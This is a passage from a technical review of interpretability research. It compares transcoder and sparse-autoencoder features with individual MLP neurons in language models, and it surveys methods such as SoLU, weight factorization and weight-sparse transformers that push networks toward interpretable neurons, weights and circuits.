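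Matches are more common in later layers. With a threshold of 0.7 and averages over each half of the model, the shares are:

| Model | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half | Share of features, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% | 17.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% | 31.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% | 3.8% |

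Neuron features account for more than half of the activations in the second half of the model for 7 of the 13 transcoders. For the other six, the share ranges from 14% to 48%. For two transcoders, the share is lower in the second half than in the first.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested which features reproduce the layer's computation, using its Jacobian, the matrix that maps small changes in the layer's input to changes in its output. At a given input, this matrix is a sum with one term per neuron, formed from the neuron's read and write directions. A transcoder's Jacobian is a similar sum over its active features. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3. It was the same with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with the other features alone. In the late layers, keeping an equal number of the model's strongest neurons matched or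 exceeded the full transcoder.

The Jacobian test is harder for features that combine neurons. Suppose two neurons with perpendicular directions contribute equally to the matrix. Two features that copy them can reach a similarity of 1, but a single feature that merges them can reach at most 0.71. The test also covers only small changes in the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check whether the results hold under larger interventions.

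In a second test, Shabalin and Piotrowski simplified the model's MLP layers and measured how much its predictions changed. When they kept only the strongest neurons and trained one linear correction per layer, the predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders. Without the correction, the predictions were much worse. The transcoders still reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately, so some of what they reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

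### Why a match does not prove that a neuron has one meaning

A transcoder imitates a layer that is itself a sum of neurons, so it can succeed by learning those neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski demonstrated this by training a new layer with the same design and width to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. In the new layer, 72.6% of the original neurons had a match above 0.7, and 52.2% had one above 0.9. When the new layer was a quarter as wide, only 6.3% had a match above 0.7. The neurons that fired most strongly were the most likely to have one.

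These experiments show that the neuron axes are a real part of the function the layer computes, as the argument about which changes of basis commute with the ReLU would suggest. But the features would match a polysemantic neuron too. The earlier neuron responds to cats and cars, which never occur together. A transcoder can copy that neuron with one feature or use a separate feature for each. Either way, one feature is active on each relevant input, so the sparsity requirement doesn't favor separate features, and copying the neuron uses fewer dictionary entries.

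To learn what a unit means, we have to look at the texts that activate it. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test in which a language model sees ten excerpts for each of two units and must assign another excerpt to the correct unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used the excerpts with the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used excerpts from the whole range of activations.

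Neuron features fire on about a third as many tokens as the neurons they match, so a transcoder can give a neuron a cleaner meaning by ignoring its weaker activations. The strongest activations matter most for the model's predictions in the replacement test, but the evidence for interpretable neurons still covers only part of what each neuron does.

### What single neurons miss

Single neurons fail most clearly on common two-word phrases, or bigrams, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well units in the first six layers of several models distinguish 1,500 of these phrases from texts that contain only one of the two words. They scored units by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron averaged 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and the best single transcoder feature averaged 0.96 to 0.99. Eight neurons together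 reached 0.98 to 0.99.

A score can be high even if no unit represents the phrase. For each phrase, Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at the text that activated the best unit most strongly. This text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. The information is therefore present in the neurons but spread over several of them, as one would expect if the model had more features than neurons and stored the rare ones in superposition.

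The transcoder's success depends partly on how it was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once matched 21.7% of the phrases, while an ordinary one with a similar AUC matched only 2.6%. The neurons matched 0.6%.

A model with more neurons also does better. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many separate groups of neurons and uses only a few on each token. One layer has about 92,000 neurons, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. In these groups, the best neuron matched 20.1% of the phrases. This is a single comparison between models that differ in many ways, but it fits the view that a shortage of neurons causes much of the mixing.

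In all eight models, the best single neuron did better on average than the best single dictionary feature across 113 classification tasks on broader concepts, such as sentiment, code and language. In Gemma 3 4B, the neuron did better on 70 tasks, the dictionary feature did better on 18, and the two tied on the rest.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a case where combining neurons clarifies their meaning. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, none of them specific to red. Some of the transcoder's features combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. A sparsity penalty favors such merging because one active feature can replace several neurons that fire together. If the neurons also fire separately in other contexts, the combination has a meaning that no single neuron has.

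### Why the studies disagree

The 2024 and 2026 results differ less when features are counted the same way. Templeton and colleagues drew features at random from the dictionary and found that most had no similar neuron. In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder at two-thirds depth, 91% of features also match no neuron. But of the roughly 47 features active on an average token, about 30 match a neuron. The other 17 come from the roughly 239,000 unmatched features, each of which fires rarely. Sampling from the dictionary therefore yields mostly features without a matching neuron, while sampling from the features active on a text yields mostly features with one.

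The studies also looked at different places in the model. Templeton and colleagues compared features in the middle of Sonnet with neurons in the layers before it, so all of their neurons came from the first half of the model. In most of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, matches are less common in that half. The residual stream adds up the outputs of many layers, so a feature in it may combine the outputs of neurons in several of them, while a transcoder has to account for only one layer.

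Even within one layer, the share of features that match neurons depends on whether they come from an SAE or a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of layer 22 in Gemma 3 4B. With a looser threshold of 0.5, only 4.4% of the features matched a neuron, and those features produced 19% of the activations. An SAE only has to reconstruct the MLP's output, whereas a transcoder also has to learn which inputs each neuron responds to.

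Finally, the measures of interpretability weighted weak activations differently. In the sorting test, the same neurons looked as interpretable as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the top of the activation range, but clearly worse when they came from the whole range. Hand inspection of random neurons, as in the study of Sonnet, can include many weak activations that contribute little to the output.

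### An SAE has axes of its own

The sparsity bias of an SAE belongs to its own hidden layer. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained minimize

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |dᵢ|,

where x is the model's activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, fᵢ is the activity of the SAE's unit i, dᵢ is the direction that the unit writes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is an L1 norm over the SAE's units, so rotating those units would generally change it. Since the units also pass through a ReLU, the SAE's hidden layer has a privileged basis for two reasons.

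The same loss does not favor the model's neurons, because rotating the model's activations together with the SAE's encoder and decoder directions leaves both terms unchanged. The earlier argument about fully connected first layers applies here too, so an SAE can find a neuron axis only if the activations themselves are arranged around it. A match between a feature and a neuron is therefore informative, but not every mismatch is as informative, because the L1 penalty also affects which directions the SAE finds.

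Suppose the model in the earlier example has one neuron for code and one for Python. Code in other languages (6% of inputs) gives the activations (1, 0), and Python (4%) gives (1, 1). An SAE could use the two neuron axes as its features, or it could use (1, 0) for code in other languages and the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) for Python:

| SAE features | Penalty on other code | Penalty on Python | Average over all inputs |
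|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.14 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 | 0.117 |

Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. The SAE would therefore have a Python feature at 45 degrees to both neurons, and its code feature would not activate on Python. Researchers call this effect feature absorption. Arora and colleagues give it as one reason to prefer neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not find it in their transcoders by default, but some of their changes to the training method produced it.

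The SAE's penalty causes the mismatch in this example, since the model has a separate neuron for each concept. The mismatch would also be stable across SAEs trained with the same penalty, because the penalty would favor the diagonal direction in each of them.

### Random features that score well

If standard tests could identify the model's own features, an SAE with random features should fail them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) checked this by training three restricted kinds of SAE on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and the second did the same with its encoder directions. The third, called soft-frozen, let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their starting values at 0.8 or above.

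The soft-frozen SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Causal editing of facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Restricted SAEs also scored within 0.07 of ordinary ones on a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept such as a profession or a programming language. Korznikov and colleagues argue that, with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

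"Soft-frozen" features are not fully random, however. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its start can also have one of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that start, far above chance in 2,304 dimensions, so training could add a good deal of real structure to each feature. The strictly random versions did worse. Their reconstructions explained 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance, and with a frozen decoder the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. These scores are still high for directions that training never changed, so a good score alone is weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model.

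Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. There were 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, and each input was a sum of about 20 of them. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs reconstructed about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of active units on each input, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent features.

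Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, and they did not examine transcoders. The artificial data also show that an SAE can miss features that are present, so not finding a neuron-aligned feature in a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

### Which features come back in a second run?

If a feature is a property of the model, a second SAE trained on the same model should find it again. Paulo and Belrose tested this and found, according to Shabalin and Piotrowski, that SAEs trained from different random starts disagree on most features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity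 above 0.7 with its own.

| Features in the transcoder | Recurring | Matching a neuron | Both | Share of activations from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

About nine in ten neuron features recur across random starts, compared with only about 3% of other features in the transcoder with 256,000 features. The largest transcoder has four times as many features as the second largest, but barely more that recur. Most activations come from features that do not recur, so much of what these transcoders describe depends on the random start.

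Many of these features did not move far from where they began. In the TopK transcoder with 262,144 features, those that match no neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting encoder direction, while the median for neuron features was close to zero. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders near neuron directions instead, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Many different dictionaries can evidently reach the same loss, and the starting point affects which one training finds, as it does with perfect fits in the simple models earlier. A high share of neuron-like features after such a start is therefore no better evidence about the language model than a low share after a random start.

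Some kinds of transcoder also have stable features that don't match neurons. JumpReLU transcoders, which give each unit a learned threshold instead of fixing the number of active units, had about 67,000 recurring features at the same width. Only 13,000 features matched a neuron, so at least 54,000 of the recurring ones did not. These are harder to explain by initialization, because most active features in the one JumpReLU transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski checked had moved far from their starting directions.

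Causal tests also give more mixed evidence than the seed test. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the stream, 63 of which closely match one of these neurons. Removing the 63 lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the 24 looser matches had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 seem to carry part of the computation, at least when the 63 are missing.

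Recurrence alone does not prove that the remaining JumpReLU features belong to the language model. Two transcoders with the same sparsity penalty could both merge the same neurons, just as two SAEs would both find the diagonal Python feature. Testing whether the features belong to the model would require changing them and checking whether the model's behavior changes as their descriptions predict. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave explaining these features to future work.

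## What happens when sparsity is imposed on neurons during training?

Another way to test whether training favors neurons with one meaning is to add pressure toward such neurons. If ordinary training already favored them strongly, the extra pressure would change little. Researchers have added this pressure through the activation function, the starting values and the weights, and in most cases the neurons became noticeably easier to interpret.

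### An activation function that favors single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the GELU in a transformer's MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Here x is the vector of values entering the activation function. The softmax turns x into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger entries getting larger weights, and each entry is then multiplied by its weight. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but lies between the axes, and it shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original length. A feature therefore keeps its strength only if it lies close to a neuron's axis.

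Elhage and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, with and without SoLU. They inspected 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if they could find an explanation for at least 80% of its strongest activations within one or two minutes. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, which has about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. This difference of about five neurons out of 60 could be chance.

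A model with SoLU alone predicted text only as well as an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalization after SoLU removed this penalty, but probably also weakened the pressure to represent features in single neurons. Normalization divides a vector by its size, so it can restore a feature that the softmax has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some features survived this way as patterns of small activations, which made them even harder to find. They took the worse performance without normalization as evidence that superposition is useful to the model.

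They later became more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones, especially when the architecture pushes the strong activations to be clean. Shabalin and Piotrowski's sorting test showed the same problem in ordinary models.

### Different neurons, same loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that monosemantic and polysemantic solutions may have the same training loss. In their main task, a fixed random matrix compressed 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 numbers. A network with a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons, two per feature, had to recover the features. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response to the features presented one by one.

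Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but higher rates produced more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four each had a nearly monosemantic neuron. Networks trained at low rates had many neurons that responded to a large fraction of the features. In diagonal networks, larger steps also favor sparser solutions, though the two effects may have different causes.

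The monosemantic neurons had negative biases (the constants added before the ReLU). A negative bias keeps a neuron silent unless its input is strong, so weak interference from other features does not activate it. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1, so low that no neuron was active, and applied a small weight decay that moved them toward zero until the neurons began to respond. They turned off the decay for the second half of training, so the final networks were solutions to the original problem. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and their loss was at least as low as before.

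The method was less reliable on a harder task, in which features could be negative and the network had to return their absolute values. More monosemantic networks had a lower loss on this task, but starting with negative biases reliably produced them only with a higher learning rate or weaker weight decay. Training can therefore fail to find monosemantic solutions even when they have a lower loss and there are enough neurons. If gradient descent strongly favored individual neurons, the learning rate and the starting biases would have mattered much less.

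### Writing each weight as a product

The product parameterization of diagonal networks can also impose sparsity more directly. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) replace each weight v of an ordinary network with a product uw and apply weight decay to both factors, which amounts to an L1 penalty on the product, as in diagonal networks. Because this penalty is explicit, the weights don't have to start close to zero, whereas in a diagonal network without weight decay they do.

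Suppose a weight is factored as v = uw, with loss (v − c)² and penalty (u² + w²)/2. The smallest value of this penalty for a given v is the L1 penalty |v|. The minimum is at v = 1 if c = 1.5, and at exactly v = 0 if c = 0.4. With a penalty of v² on an unfactored weight, the minima would be at 0.75 and 0.2. Ziyin and Wang prove that the factored loss has no additional bad solutions, because each local minimum of the factored loss corresponds to a local minimum of the loss with the L1 penalty, and vice versa.

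Gradient descent works badly with a directly added L1 penalty because the penalty's slope jumps at zero, so the weights step back and forth across zero without settling there. In lasso problems with a known solution, Ziyin and Wang found that the factored model reached that solution at every level of sparsity, while gradient descent on the L1 penalty never produced a sparse one. Factoring an image classifier made each training step less than 5% slower.

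Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) use more than two factors per weight in *Deep Weight Factorization*. With weight decay, extra factors favor sparsity more strongly, as they do in deeper diagonal networks, but they also make training harder. If four factors are drawn from a normal distribution, their product has a kurtosis of 81. Most weights then start so close to zero that they barely move, and a few start very large. Kolb and colleagues avoid this by excluding very small and very large starting values. In a small fully connected network with four factors per weight, a high learning rate left only 0.6% of the weights nonzero, while a low rate gave the same accuracy on new data but no sparsity.

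### Where the zeros lie

These zeros are individual weights. Each weight in an MLP layer's first matrix connects one coordinate of the residual stream to one neuron, so the penalty depends on the axes of both. Rotating the stream generally turns a matrix with many zeros into one with none. Factoring the weights therefore singles out axes in the stream as well as the neuron axes, whereas the ordinary architecture does not single out any axes in the stream.

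The designer can also make a whole group of weights go to zero together by giving the group one shared extra factor, because weight decay then penalizes the group's length. When each group contains one neuron's incoming weights, this removes whole neurons but leaves the remaining neurons' weight vectors free to point in any direction. Ziyin generalizes the method to directions in parameter space that the designer chooses.

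A network with few nonzero weights can still have neurons that respond to more than one feature. In the earlier task of outputting x₁ + x₂, where x₁ signals a cat and x₂ a car, one mixed neuron needs three nonzero weights, two incoming and one outgoing, while two pure neurons need four. An L1 penalty on the weights also favors the mixed neuron, at 2.83 against 4. But if the network must output x₁ and x₂ separately, two pure neurons need four nonzero weights, while the same pair rotated by 45 degrees needs seven. Like the norm over neurons, weight sparsity thus favors pure neurons when the task requires keeping the features separate.

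### Transformers with few nonzero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied much stronger pressure toward sparsity to language models. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, using a version of Adam with weight decay. After every step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They kept fewer and fewer entries over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in a layer.

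To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the correct token. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and single coordinates that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. An optimizer selected the nodes by balancing the task loss against the number of nodes kept. The researchers froze every other node at its average value over the training data.

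The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Sparsity and size affected the models differently:

| Change to the model | Prediction of code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | worse | smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | better | smaller |

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A sparse model also has to be much wider than a dense one to predict equally well, so part of the gain in interpretability may come from having more neurons to share among the features.

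The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. When Gao and colleagues examined the nodes on all kinds of code, only some were monosemantic. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

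Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and lead the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with maps between its activations and those of a dense model. They changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. The dense model therefore seems to represent the same information, but along a direction that need not match any of its coordinates.

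Removing weights after training does not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares a dense vision transformer with versions pruned after training. Circuits at 70% and 90% sparsity contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's circuits, roughly the reduction that removing weights at random would give. When circuits had to reproduce their model equally well, the share of the model's nodes they contained was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points higher for four pruned models than for the dense model. These models were far less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues and processed images, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that sparsity has to be imposed while the network is learning its features.

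### Do the pruned circuits match the model?

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the main results on models trained on simple stories, but questioned whether the circuits showed how the models work. On two tasks about pronouns, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. Four other findings suggested that the pruning method can find circuits that the full model does not use.

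1. **Pruning could solve a meaningless task.** The circuit had to produce "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".
2. **Pruning removed an important step.** In the complete model, an attention head looked back strongly at the name. In the circuit, it attended equally to every word, and the circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded almost only to names.
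3. **Nodes changed their roles.** One node detected questions in the circuit, but its activation in the complete model did not predict whether a sentence was a question.
4. **Circuits generalized differently.** The task was to choose the pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence, and pruning used only sentences where the two had different genders. A circuit can then succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The complete model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when the genders were the same, so it did not use this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero in same-gender sentences.

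The final normalization may be part of the explanation. Pruning shrinks the activations, so normalization enlarges whatever the remaining nodes contribute. When the researcher fixed the normalization scale at its value in the complete model, circuits became much larger. They generalized better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this did not fully solve the problem.

The critique concerns the pruning method, not weight-sparse training. It also applies most directly to a variant of the method, because the researcher set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values. Using averages usually gave larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task, but the researcher thought those circuits might have been more faithful.

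In the discussion that followed, a researcher who works on breaking models' weights into components reported similar problems. A method that can remove many nodes at once can select nodes whose effects cancel to give the right answer. The researcher recommended removing random or deliberately difficult subsets instead, and suspected, without having checked, that the problem affects recent work on neuron circuits in ordinary models. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by ranking them individually, which leaves less room for such cancellation than searching over combinations.

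Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other inputs. They did show that removing a circuit's nodes from an otherwise intact model severely damaged its performance on the task. Their bracket circuit has stronger support, because it correctly predicted an unexpected mistake by the full model.

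### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single weights rather than circuits. They set one weight in an MLP layer to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule describing these places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not. To pass, the rule must apply to no more than half of the text, and restoring the weight must recover at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second. They count a weight as robustly interpretable only if its rule reliably passes on ten new samples of text.

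| Model | Passed on one new sample | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. The two story models, which come from the February 2026 critique, give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparse training made a nonzero weight about six times as likely to have a simple rule, and this result didn't depend on a choice of circuit. But about 85% to 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no such rule. The true share of interpretable weights may be higher, since the rules use only nearby tokens and can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the rates by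 up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

A neuron with one clear label can combine several narrower conditions, each carried by its own interpretable weights. One neuron in the sparse code model fires mostly on numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found separate rules for its nine nonzero incoming weights, including rules for numbers with one, two and three digits. A neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted". Some of its weights activate it on these verbs, while others suppress it on verbs of thought or respond to punctuation.
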